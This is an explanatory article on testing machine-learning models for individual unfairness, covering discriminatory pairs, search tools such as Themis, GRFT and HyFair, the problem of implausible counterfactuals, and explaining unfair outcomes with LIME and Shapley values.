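# Explaining why a model treats individuals unfairly, and using the explanation to repair it

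## What it means for a model to treat an individual unfairly

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that studies whether automated decisions disadvantage people because of characteristics such as sex, race or age. Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial, and a model that learns from past decisions can also learn the discrimination in them. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers on testing software for this fault and found that 89% of publications on the subject had appeared since 2019.

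A test can establish that a model decides differently about two people who differ only in race, but not which input, which training records or which part of the model made the difference. Without knowing this, the bank's engineers have little to guide a repair. Explainable AI, a neighbouring field, offers many methods for explaining a model's output, but Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) found in *On Explaining Unfairness* that few researchers had applied those methods to unfairness.

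### Protected attributes, counterfactuals and fairness bugs

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not change the decision. People choose which attributes to protect before any test begins. Programs are often meant to discriminate, in the sense of telling things apart. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives the example of software that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

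Write x for the record of one person and f(x) for the model's decision, which in the simplest case is either favourable (the loan approved) or unfavourable (the loan denied). Now change the protected attribute in the record, and with it whatever necessarily follows: if sex changes from male to female, "husband" has to become "wife". The altered record, x′, is the *counterfactual* of x. The two records form a *discriminatory pair* when

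f(x) ≠ f(x′)

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition. How it applies depends largely on what one allows to "follow" from the protected attribute. Many models return a probability instead of a yes or no, and two probabilities will rarely be exactly equal. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a pair as discriminatory only when the outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance, ε.

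A *fairness bug* is a fault in a model or program that produces discriminatory pairs. The term comes from software engineering, where Chen and colleagues define it more loosely as any imperfection that makes a system fail to meet its required fairness conditions. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) keeps that definition and adds that such a bug is a quality defect as well as an ethical wrong, because the model assigns wrong labels.

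### Similar people, similar outcomes

A discriminatory pair compares a person with an altered copy of the same person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had earlier proposed a wider rule, which compares any two people: a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people with respect to the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are wholly different. The classifier M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities lie. The rule is then

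D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose a loan decision has two outcomes and D is the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants differ by 0.1 in creditworthiness and one has a 60% chance, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

The pair test is a special case of Dwork's rule. If we set the distance between x and x′ to zero, because they differ in nothing that ought to matter, the rule requires identical outcomes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) therefore describes Dwork's rule as a generalisation of the pair test. But the general rule requires somebody to supply d for every two people. Dwork and colleagues count access to such a metric among the most challenging aspects of their framework, and imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The pair test requires only a way to build x′, and the model's output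 on one record then serves as the standard for the other.

### Why equal approval rates are not enough

*Group fairness* means that some statistic is equal across groups. The simplest version, statistical parity, requires each group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Anyone with a table of outcomes can check it, but it can miss individual unfairness completely.

Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank whose applicants are either green or purple. If its software favours the green applicant in one pair of otherwise identical applications and the purple applicant in another, both pairs are treated unfairly, but the differences cancel out when averaged across the two groups. Eight hypothetical applicants, one green and one purple for each of four financial profiles, are enough to show this.

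| Profile | Income | Savings | Green applicant | Purple applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 2,000 | approved | refused |
| B | 35,000 | 1,000 | refused | approved |
| C | 60,000 | 20,000 | approved | approved |
| D | 12,000 | 0 | refused | refused |
| Approval rate | | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Statistical parity holds exactly, but A and B are still discriminatory pairs. The model denied a loan to the purple applicant with profile A, though it would have approved a green applicant with the same finances.

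Stricter group measures can also miss this. Equalized odds, for example, requires the groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay and the same rate among people who would not. Suppose everyone with profile A, B or C would repay and nobody with profile D would. The bank then approves two of the three people in each group who would repay and nobody who would not, so it satisfies equalized odds.

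A decision-maker can also accept two groups at equal rates while using a different procedure for each. In another of Galhotra and colleagues' examples, the bank lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the largest savings. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that their later failure seems to justify discrimination.

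Individual and group fairness are separate requirements, and a model can meet either one while failing the other. For example, a lender that looks only at income and savings will approve more old people than young ones wherever the old are richer, even though changing the age on any one application wouldn't change the decision. Galhotra and colleagues describe a real case from 2016, when Amazon's software for choosing areas for free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods. It didn't consider race explicitly, but it used other inputs that were correlated with race. Dwork and colleagues proved that their rule guarantees statistical parity between two groups only if the groups are close to each other under the metric d.

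### A hiring program small enough to check by hand

One toy program recurs in this literature. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, used it to show how a computer might prove a decision procedure fair or unfair, and Akash and colleagues reprint it in *Fairness Invariants*. The program reads two numbers about a job applicant: the rank r of the applicant's college, where lower is better, and years of experience, e. It hires the applicant if

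r ≤ 5 or e − r > −5

Graduates of the top five colleges get the job whatever their experience. Everyone else needs experience greater than their college's rank minus five.

The decision does not use ethnicity directly, but a second small program uses it to generate the population of applicants. That program draws college ranks from a bell curve centred on 25, with a standard deviation of 10, and years of experience from one centred on 10, with a standard deviation of 5. It then adds 5 to the college rank of applicants from one ethnic group, to represent a minority whose members tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. College rank is therefore a *proxy*, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute.

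Suppose an applicant from outside the group has a college rank of 16 and 13 years of experience. Because the rank is above 5, the program hires only if experience minus rank is greater than −5. Here it is 13 − 16 = −3, so the program hires the applicant. The counterfactual is the same person as a member of the group, with the same experience but a rank that rises by 5 to 21. The difference is now 13 − 21 = −8, so the program refuses. If the rank did not change with group membership, the two outputs would agree for every applicant. Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 applicants and a counterfactual for each, and found 2,250 discriminatory pairs, or 7.5%.

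The program also fails a group test. Given the bell curves, it hires about 19% of applicants from outside the group and about 9% of those inside it. In *Quantifying Program Bias*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) built a verification tool, FairSquare, and used it to prove that the ratio of the second rate to the first is below 0.9, the minimum they had set. They then changed the program to multiply experience by five before subtracting the rank, and proved with the tool that the new version meets the minimum. It still produces discriminatory pairs. An applicant with 2 years of experience and a rank of 14 now scores 10 − 14 = −4 and gets the job, while the counterpart inside the group, with a rank of 14 + 5 = 19, scores 10 − 19 = −9 and does not.

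The original program would also violate Dwork's rule for another reason. Of two applicants with 13 years of experience, one with a rank of 17.9 gets the job and one with a rank of 18.1 is refused, though no sensible metric would place them far apart. Every sharp cut-off has this effect, and Dwork and colleagues avoid it by letting the classifier assign probabilities. Under the pair test, the cut-off is unfair only if a protected attribute moves an applicant across it.

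### Two questions about one refusal

The program refused the applicant with rank 21 and 13 years of experience because the college is not in the top five and experience minus rank is −8, when it has to exceed −5. A helpful explanation might add that the applicant would have got the job with more than 16 years of experience. This is called a "counterfactual explanation", and Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn against confusing it with the counterfactual used in fairness. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the record that would reverse the decision, whereas a fairness test changes the protected attribute and requires the decision to stay the same.

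Everything in that answer is correct, and none of it hints at discrimination.

We can instead ask why the program refused this person but accepted the counterpart. Experience can't explain the difference, since both have 13 years. The difference comes from ethnicity and the five points of rank that came with it, which lowered the score from −3 to −8, past the cut-off.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton the principle that an answer to this kind of question must cite a difference between the histories of the two events. For example, the beak and feathers don't explain why a program labelled a picture a crow and not a magpie, because magpies have them too. Miller also distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened, from "why P here but Q there?", where both did. A question about a discriminatory pair is of the second kind, because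 the program has produced both decisions, even if the counterpart is an invented person.

The answer to the plain question did mention college rank, but that clue would not reliably lead a reader to the discrimination, because the answer mentioned experience just as prominently and would read much the same for people who suffered no discrimination. For example, another member of the group has 13 years of experience and a college rank of 30. The program gives this person a score of −17 and refuses them. It also refuses their counterpart outside the group, who has a rank of 25 and a score of −12. Judged alone, both members of the group had too little experience for the college they attended. Only the one with rank 21 would have got the job but for ethnicity, and nobody can discover that without running the program a second time. Albarghouthi and colleagues use a term from program verification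 for this, calling individual fairness a "hyperproperty", which is a property of several runs taken together, and they check it by reasoning about two copies of the program at once.

An answer to the comparative question can take several forms:

- It can name features, dividing the gap between the two outputs among the inputs.
- It can trace a causal path, which in the hiring program leads from ethnicity to college rank to the decision.
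- It can state a rule that describes, in terms of ordinary features, where many discriminatory pairs lie.
- It can identify training records from which the model learned the difference; *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) asks, for instance, how a model's unfairness would change if its training data had come from a different group.
- It can point to parts of the model, such as individual units inside a neural network, that produce the difference.

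### The models and the data

The hiring program amounts to a small *decision tree*, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record and reaches a decision at the end of each path. It first checks whether the rank is at most 5 and, if not, whether experience minus rank exceeds −5, so anyone can follow the path that led to a refusal.

A *neural network* has no such path to follow. It consists of layers of neurons, simple units that each multiply the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights and add up the results. In the common design, a neuron replaces a negative sum with zero before passing it on, and a final layer turns the last sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Even in the networks in this research, which are tiny by current standards, an engineer can read every weight and still not see why two applicants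 fared differently. The 20 networks that Akash and colleagues examine in *Fairness Invariants* have between 10 and 318 neurons.

Three public datasets recur in the experiments. Adult Census, documented on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page, has 48,842 records from the 1994 United States census with 14 features each, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The features include sex, race, age and a relationship field with the values "husband" and "wife", so changing a person's sex without changing that field can produce an impossible person. Bank Marketing, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) page, has 45,211 records of telephone campaigns by a Portuguese bank. The task is to predict from 16 features whether a client will take out a term deposit, and Akash and colleagues treat age as the protected attribute.

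COMPAS is a commercial program that scores American defendants on their risk of committing another crime. Researchers also give that name to the defendant records that the news organisation ProPublica used to examine the program in 2016. Galhotra and colleagues report that the program wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This difference in error rates is a finding about groups, but the records can also be used for pair tests, and Akash and colleagues use a version with 6,908 records.

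None of the three datasets records an employer's or a lender's decision. The label in Adult Census records income, and researchers use "high income" as a proxy for a favourable outcome, as *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* does. A discriminatory pair in this dataset means that the model's prediction of someone's income changes with their sex or race. That person would lose a loan only if a lender acted on the prediction. In Bank Marketing, it is not obvious which prediction is better for the client.

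## Finding the pairs to be explained

An explanation of a model's unfairness can cover only the unfairness that somebody has found. Even a short loan form allows more combinations of answers than anyone can run through a model, so researchers must choose which records to try. If they never try records of older applicants, an explanation based on the results won't cover how the model treats those applicants.

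Researchers usually report the number of discriminatory cases, which are records that form a discriminatory pair with at least one of their counterfactuals.

### Random sampling

Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues built in 2017, generates records at random. The user lists the features and their permitted values, and Themis picks each value with equal probability. For each record, it then tries the other values of the protected attribute and stops as soon as the model's output changes. The *causal discrimination score* is the share of records for which the output changes.

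Themis decides how many records to draw as it goes along. After r records, of which a share p turned out to be discriminatory, the margin of error is

error = z* √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z* depends on the confidence the user wants and is 1.96 for 95%. Themis stops when the error falls below a limit chosen by the user. If 7.5% of records are discriminatory, as in the hiring program, a margin of one percentage point takes about 2,700 records.

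Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose effect on decisions exceeds a threshold set by the user. If changing race alters the decision for 10% of records, then changing race, age or both must alter it for at least 10%. So once race exceeds the threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that includes race. This shortcut made the test suites 100 to 1,000 times smaller on average. Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to test 20 pieces of decision software. Developers had designed 12 of them to avoid discrimination, but some of those still discriminated heavily.

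A score computed this way covers all possible inputs, including many that no customer would ever submit. A bank may care only about people like its own applicants, so Themis also accepts a list of records or a description of the population. Galhotra and colleagues call the resulting score "apparent discrimination", and it can be higher or lower than the score for all possible inputs.

Random sampling is slow when discrimination is rare. If one record in 10,000 is discriminatory, Themis will need about 10,000 attempts to find the first. But unlike the guided searches that followed, random sampling can be used to estimate how common discrimination is. A guided search targets records where discrimination is expected, so its success rate is a poor guide to how many people the model would treat unfairly.

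### Searching near the cases already found

Most later tools work in stages, which *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) sets out as a common framework. They first select starting records, called seeds, from the dataset. Themis has only a seed stage. In the later tools, a global phase then searches outward from the seeds across the range of possible inputs until it finds discriminatory cases, and a local phase makes small changes to those cases to find more nearby.

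The choice of seeds limits every later step. Ma and colleagues proposed training a second model on the same data with the protected attributes altered, then using the records on which the two models disagree as seeds. When they gave four existing tools these seeds in place of their own, the average number of discriminatory cases found rose from 1,803 to 3,038. They also chose seeds from different kinds of case, because similar seeds lead to similar results.

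*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents ExpGA, which uses feature attribution to choose its seeds. For tabular data, it uses LIME, which estimates how much each feature of a record contributed to the model's output. A record becomes a seed if its protected attribute ranks high enough among the features, and the researchers set the cut-off so that about a fifth of records would qualify.

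A genetic algorithm then breeds new records from the seeds:

1. It makes two versions of each record with opposite values of the protected attribute. The record's fitness is the difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to the two versions.
2. It selects records for the next generation, favouring those with higher fitness.
3. It exchanges features between pairs of records, giving one person's occupation and working hours to another, for example.
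4. It changes a few ordinary features at random, and checks each new record for discrimination.

ExpGA needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on models whose internals are hidden. On a neural network trained on Adult Census, with sex protected, it found 141,049 discriminatory cases in an hour, while an earlier tool, AEQUITAS, found 1,797. When Fan and colleagues kept the seeds but replaced the breeding with random exploration, no more than 6% of the records they tried were discriminatory, compared with an average of 49% for the full method.

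ExpGA's dependence on LIME is a weakness, because the search starts only where LIME ranks the protected attribute highly. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran ExpGA on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on Adult Census. ExpGA found 10,283 cases for sex but only 286 for race. The researchers attribute such failures to weak explanations.

### Records that resemble real people

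A genetic search does not ensure that the records it invents are plausible. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a test case in which a lender approves a loan to a 10-year-old. A fault that appears only in such records may never affect anyone, and explaining it would mislead the people deciding on a repair.

Their own method, LIMI, draws its records from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an artificial record, and the other network learns to tell artificial records from real ones. After training, the generator produces records with roughly the same patterns as the dataset. The space of all possible lists z is the generator's *latent space*.

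LIMI generates a million records, asks the model under test to classify them, and keeps those classified with high confidence. It then fits a flat boundary in the latent space between the favourable and the unfavourable ones:

w · z + b = 0

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Records near the model's real boundary are the likeliest to change sides when the protected attribute changes. With w scaled to length one, LIMI can move any z straight to the flat boundary in a single step:

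z₀ = z − (w · z + b) w

Because the real boundary is usually curved, LIMI also tries one point a short distance to each side of z₀. It turns the three points back into records and tests each by changing the protected attribute, stopping at the first discriminatory case.

To check that the cases were realistic, Xiao and colleagues compared the distribution of each feature and the relationships between pairs of features with those in the original data. LIMI scored above 80% for similarity in every setting, on average about 20% better than the six other methods. The score measures how well a set of cases matches the dataset as a whole, so an individual case may still be unrealistic.

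### More starting points and a simpler local search

In *Dissecting Global Search* (2025), Quan, Li and colleagues tested how best to divide a search's effort between the two phases. They gave three earlier tools 100,000 local steps each. One of them, EIDIG, uses the network's gradients, which measure how fast its output changes with each input. EIDIG found 15,438 cases when it took 1,000 steps around each of 100 starting cases, and 24,834 when it took 200 steps around each of 500. The other two tools also did better with more starting cases.

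Their tool, GRFT, therefore uses a genetic algorithm in the global phase and almost no guidance in the local one. It makes 100 variations of each seed and breeds them as ExpGA does, but its fitness adds up the differences between a record's output and the outputs of all its counterfactuals:

fitness(x) = Σₖ |f(x) − f(xₖ)|

After GRFT finds some discriminatory cases, it raises or lowers one ordinary feature by a single step, chosen at random. If the altered record is still discriminatory, the tool keeps it and continues from there. Otherwise it goes back and tries another step.

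Quan and colleagues ran their experiments on 261 models: 5 ordinary networks, 64 repaired ones and 192 compressed to run on small devices. On the ordinary networks, GRFT found an average of 358,843 cases in 68 seconds, while EIDIG found 145,420 in more than three hours. On Bank Marketing, however, EIDIG found 257,761 cases and GRFT found 138,389.

The choice of search can change how effective a repair appears. One repair retrains a network on extra copies of its records with the protected attribute changed and the label kept. In networks repaired this way, ExpGA found an average of 620 cases and GRFT found 7,217. An engineer using only ExpGA could have greatly overestimated how much discrimination the repair had removed.

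Hundreds of thousands of cases may come from only a few discriminatory regions. In ordinary networks, nearly 99% of GRFT's cases came from the local phase, so many differ from another case by one step in one feature. The counts also vary between experiments. Xiao and colleagues report that LIMI found 261,504 cases in a network trained on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, with age as the protected attribute. Quan and colleagues tested LIMI on their own network for the same dataset and attribute and found none.

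### Solving for a counterexample

A search can't prove that a model has no discriminatory pairs, however long it runs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, which begins with a method that can, in principle, prove this. The method gives two copies of the network the same ordinary features but different protected attributes, then uses a solver to find the inputs that make the two outputs differ the most.

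For this, HyFair has to express the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. But a neuron replaces negative sums with zero, which is not a linear operation. HyFair therefore writes each neuron's sum as x − s, where x is the neuron's output and neither x nor s is negative. It adds a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and forces either x or s to be zero. A sum of −3 then gives x = 0 and s = 3, while a sum of 2 gives x = 2 and s = 0.

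If the largest possible difference between a pair's outputs exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, the solver returns a counterexample. Otherwise, the network has no such pair.

HyFair then looks for people whose treatment varies most. A model is *k-discriminant* for a person if it gives k distinguishable outputs when only the protected attributes vary. With a threshold of 0.05, we can divide the scores from 0 to 1 into 20 equal intervals and count how many the person's scores fall into. If five versions of one applicant receive 0.12, 0.13, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.52, the scores fall into three intervals, so k = 3.

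Solving for a high k directly would need a copy of the network for every distinct output, which quickly becomes too expensive. HyFair uses simulated annealing instead. At each step it proposes either the solver's latest solution or, less often, a random record from the data, and counts the distinct outputs. It accepts any improvement. It also sometimes accepts a worse record, with probability

exp(−(fall in k) / temperature)

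so that the search doesn't get stuck. A fall from 15 to 12 has a 37% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 3 and a 5% chance at a temperature of 1. When progress stalls, HyFair asks the solver for a new starting point.

Akash and colleagues compared HyFair's solver stage with Fairify, an earlier verification tool that uses a different kind of solver. HyFair found more counterexamples in the same time on 17 of 20 networks, and on five of these Fairify found none. On two Bank Marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, HyFair found no counterexamples and Akash and colleagues treated both networks as certified fair, but Fairify had found discriminatory cases in each. In BM7, those cases had up to about five distinct outputs. The certificates are therefore hard to accept as proofs, and Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on a time limit and on the starting record.

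The annealing stage made less difference. In the 18 networks where they ran it, its highest k was never more than one above that of a simple random walk.

### Which cases to explain first

Hundreds of thousands of cases are too many to study individually. One way to choose among them is by the number of distinct outputs. In one Adult Census network, AC2, HyFair's annealing search found an average of 2,245 counterexamples, and only about 4 of them reached the maximum of 19 distinct outputs. Each output is one of 20 intervals of the predicted chance of a high income, so in those cases the prediction for the same person ranged from below 10% to at least 90%, depending on sex, race and age.

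DICE, a tool from Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), measures severity in bits of protected information. It also goes on to locate the neurons responsible. Suppose the protected attributes have m possible combinations. DICE runs one person through the model with all of them and puts nearly equal outputs into the same group. If there are k groups, with sizes n₁ to nₖ, it can calculate severity in two ways:

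Min-entropy: Q∞ = log₂ k

Shannon entropy: Q₁ = log₂ m − Σ (nᵢ / m) log₂ nᵢ

Min-entropy depends only on the number of groups, whereas Shannon entropy also depends on their sizes. Monjezi and colleagues illustrate this with four people and 16 combinations of sex, race and age.

| Person | Sizes of the groups | Distinct outputs | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
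| 2 | sixteen groups of 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.875 | 2.3 |

An ordinary pair test would treat persons 2, 3 and 4 alike. Min-entropy ranks person 4 above person 3, and Shannon entropy reverses that order. Monjezi and colleagues prefer min-entropy for setting priorities because they consider the discrimination against person 4 more subtle and complex. But half of person 4's 16 versions receive the same output, so one could reasonably regard person 3 as worse off.

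Because log₂ k increases with k, DICE's min-entropy and HyFair's k-discrimination rank people identically if they group the outputs in the same way. But DICE uses a finer tolerance, 0.025, and breaks ties in the number of groups in favor of the person whose outputs are further apart. On Adult Census, it generated about 230,600 test cases in an hour, of which an average of 6 had the highest severity.

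The ranking works less well when the protected attributes have few values. In Bank Marketing, where age has nine groups, more than 5,000 of DICE's cases tied for first place. If the only protected attribute is sex, with two values, k can only be 1 or 2, and every discriminatory case ties.

A high k doesn't necessarily mean that the decision differs between versions of an applicant. Suppose a lender approves every score of 0.5 or more. An applicant whose nine versions score between 0.02 and 0.42 can have k = 9, even though the lender refuses all nine. Another applicant, who scores 0.44 as a woman and 0.56 as a man, has k = 2 and is refused the loan because of her sex. It would make sense to select the cases in which the decision changes and rank those by k.

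### Counterfactuals that could not exist

All of these results depend on whether the counterfactual is a possible person. Most of the tools change only the protected attribute, so in Adult Census they produce records of women listed as husbands. LIMI has the same problem, because its generator makes the first record realistic but the test then changes only the protected attribute. Xiao and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the average correlation among the attributes in Adult Census is only 0.09. But the average can be low even if one pair of attributes is strongly linked, and people listed as husbands are nearly always men.

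HyFair uses a few rules of thumb to rule out impossible counterfactuals, such as a woman who is a husband, but Akash and colleagues accept that some may still be unrealistic. The problem could be worse for k-discrimination than for a simple pair test, because HyFair tries every combination of sex, race and age. A few impossible combinations can add distinct outputs and raise a case's ranking.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how often this leads to a wrong result. Their graphical tool, FairLay-ML, generates test cases by Themis's method and lets the user edit them. The researchers picked 100 cases at random from tests on Adult Census, with sex as the protected attribute, and adjusted the related features by hand to produce more sensible counterfactuals.

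| | Still discriminatory after adjustment | Not discriminatory after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple test found discrimination | 37 | 21 |
| Simple test found none | 16 | 26 |

The simple test reported 58 cases of discrimination, but 21 of them (36%) disappeared when the counterfactual was adjusted to make sense. It also missed 16 of the 53 cases found after adjustment (30%). In one false alarm, the model predicted a high income for a black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was listed as a husband. Changing only his sex reversed the prediction, but also changing "husband" to "wife" restored it. The sample is small, and the figures depend on the researchers' judgement about what to adjust, but an engineer who tried to explain every reported case would probably spend much of that time on faults that don't exist.

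Changing a person's sex in a record means swapping "husband" for "wife", but it is hard to decide what else would have been different. Sex may affect a person's occupation, working hours and whether they married, and adjusting for these effects requires a causal account of how each feature depends on sex. For the hiring program, this account comes from the second program, which generates the applicants, but nobody has an equivalent for the people in a census. Two researchers with different causal assumptions can therefore build different counterfactuals from the same record and disagree about whether the model discriminated.

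Yu and colleagues also asked 17 students at the University of Texas at El Paso to construct a counterfactual. The students started with a man for whom the model predicted a high income, changed his sex to female, and could change up to seven features in total. They had to reverse the prediction while keeping the new person possible and similar to the original. Nine succeeded, making between two and seven changes.

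Other students then gave 12 assessments of these counterfactuals. In all 12, the student agreed the person could exist, but in 6 the student said the person was no longer similar enough to the original, in one case because the level of education had changed. The students also disagreed about particular features. Some thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife, and some thought a different country of origin made someone a different person. Most students also tried changing the person's race to black, which they considered realistic and likely to matter. But if race and sex change together, a different prediction can't be attributed to sex alone.

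## Attributing an unfair outcome to features

Suppose a search has produced a discriminatory pair, and someone has checked that the counterfactual describes a person who could exist. The engineer wants to know which features made the model treat the two people differently. *Feature attribution* assigns each input a numerical share of the model's output, or of the gap between two outputs. Researchers designed most attribution methods to explain one decision at a time, so the methods need some adaptation to explain unfairness.

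### A simple model around one case

LIME, which ExpGA uses to choose its seeds, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one around a single record. Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), in *LimeOut*, describe the steps:

1. LIME invents neighbours of the record x by altering some of its features.
2. It runs the model f on each neighbour z.
3. It gives nearer neighbours more weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
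4. It fits a linear model g, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results.

The fitting step minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The coefficients of g are the attributions. For one person in Adult Census, Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020), in *Making ML models fairer through explanations*, report that having no capital gains contributed 0.29 towards a prediction of low income, while "husband" contributed 0.15 towards high income.

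The result depends on σ. If the neighbourhood is too large, no straight line fits the model across all of it. If it is too small, only a few neighbours count and even a constant fits them.

In the hiring program, one year of experience offsets one point of college rank. If the refused applicant's neighbours vary equally in both features, LIME will give the two features coefficients of about the same size and opposite sign. These coefficients correctly describe how the program behaves near this applicant, but they don't explain why the counterpart got the job, because the counterpart has the same experience. LIME explains one record and its surroundings, so a method that explains why two people got different outcomes has to include the second person.

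### Dividing the difference between two people

Shapley values make this possible. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, give the formula. For a set N of n players, let v(S) be what a smaller group S would win by itself. Player i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

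where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first makes the total an average over all the orders in which the players could arrive. The shares always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full team's winnings and those of an empty one.

To explain a model, we treat its features as the players. We also need a *baseline*, which supplies the values of the features that have not yet joined. For a discriminatory pair, the natural baseline is the counterpart. We start with the counterpart's record and replace its features, one at a time, with those of the refused applicant. Counting a job as 1 and a refusal as 0, the hiring pair gives:

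| Features taken from the refused applicant | Rank | Experience | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 | −3 | 1 |
| Rank | 21 | 13 | −8 | 0 |
| Experience | 16 | 13 | −3 | 1 |
| Both | 21 | 13 | −8 | 0 |

With two features, each order of arrival counts for half:

φ(rank) = ½ (0 − 1) + ½ (0 − 1) = −1

φ(experience) = ½ (1 − 1) + ½ (0 − 0) = 0

The attribution assigns the whole difference to college rank and none to experience. Ethnicity also gets no share because it is not an input to the decision. Even if we added it as a third player, its share would be zero because it would not change any output. The attribution identifies the input through which the discrimination entered the program, but it can't show that ethnicity caused the difference in rank.

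The choice of baseline determines what the attributions explain. Suppose we had used an average applicant from outside the group, with a rank of 25 and 10 years of experience. The program refuses that person too, with a score of −15, and it refuses every combination of that person's features with our applicant's. Both features would get an attribution of zero, and the explanation would not show the unfair treatment.

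Shares are harder to interpret when features act together. For example, a woman works part-time and has spent two years in her job, and her counterfactual is a man who works full-time and has spent five years in his. One lender refuses only people who work part-time and have spent less than three years in their job, while another refuses anyone who meets either condition.

| Features taken from the woman's record | First lender | Second lender |
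|---|---|---|
| Neither | approved | approved |
| Working hours | approved | refused |
| Years in the job | approved | refused |
| Both | refused | refused |

At the first lender, neither feature changes the decision until the other has been added, so whichever is added second gets the full −1 and each averages −½. At the second lender, whichever is added first gets the full −1, and each again averages −½. Although the attributions are identical, giving the woman the man's working hours would get her a loan from the first lender but not from the second. The attributions therefore divide the difference between two outputs fairly, but they don't predict what would happen if someone corrected one feature.

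Exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation, because every added feature doubles the number of groups. The 14 features of Adult Census give 16,384 groups. SHAP, the best-known software for the purpose, usually estimates the values from a sample of groups. One version fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the sampled groups so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

### From one pair to a gap between groups

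An engineer who must repair a model needs to know more than why it failed one person. Begley and colleagues divide a group gap among the features, using the difference between two groups' average outputs as the amount to be shared. For any set of features S, define

V(S) = (average output for group 0) − (average output for group 1)

where each person keeps their own values for the features in S and receives the rest from someone drawn at random from the whole dataset. If S is empty, both groups consist of random people and V is zero. If S contains every feature, V is the model's actual gap. The Shapley formula then gives each feature a share, and the shares add up to the gap. The protected attribute need not be an input, because the method uses it only to sort people into groups.

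In the hiring program, the two groups' hiring rates differ by about ten percentage points. Experience follows the same bell curve in both groups and is independent of college rank, so the method attributes the whole gap to college rank. This agrees with the result for the single pair.

The agreement is not guaranteed, because a decomposition of a group gap can explain only the unfairness that the gap measures. For the imaginary bank with green and purple applicants, every V(S) is zero, so colour and finances both receive an attribution of zero even though there are discriminatory pairs.

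Begley and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network trained on Adult Census, with sex as the protected attribute. They also calculated how much each feature contributed to accuracy. Marital status contributed most to accuracy and was also a major source of the gap. An engineer could use the two figures to decide whether to keep the feature, but they don't show whether it is a legitimate reason for a decision. The gap here is a difference in average predicted probabilities. It equals the difference in approval rates only if the lender approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability. If the lender uses a fixed cut-off, the gap in approval rates may be larger or smaller.

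*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) argues that a Shapley-based decomposition published by Lundberg in 2020 is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove that two groups have equal outcomes. In Begley's version, whether the two groups have equal average outputs depends on the sum of the shares, so no single share can prove or disprove it.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, propose a simpler calculation. First measure the gap S, then shuffle the values of one feature j among all the people in the dataset, and measure the gap again. Repeat this K times. The feature's contribution is

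iⱼ = S − (1/K) Σₖ Sₖⱼ

where Sₖⱼ is the gap after the k-th shuffle. If the gap is 10 points and averages 4 points after shuffling, the feature's contribution is 6. A negative contribution means that the gap grew when the feature lost its information, so the feature had been holding the gap down. In the hiring program, shuffling college rank removes the whole gap in hiring rates and shuffling experience leaves it unchanged, so this method also assigns all ten points to rank.

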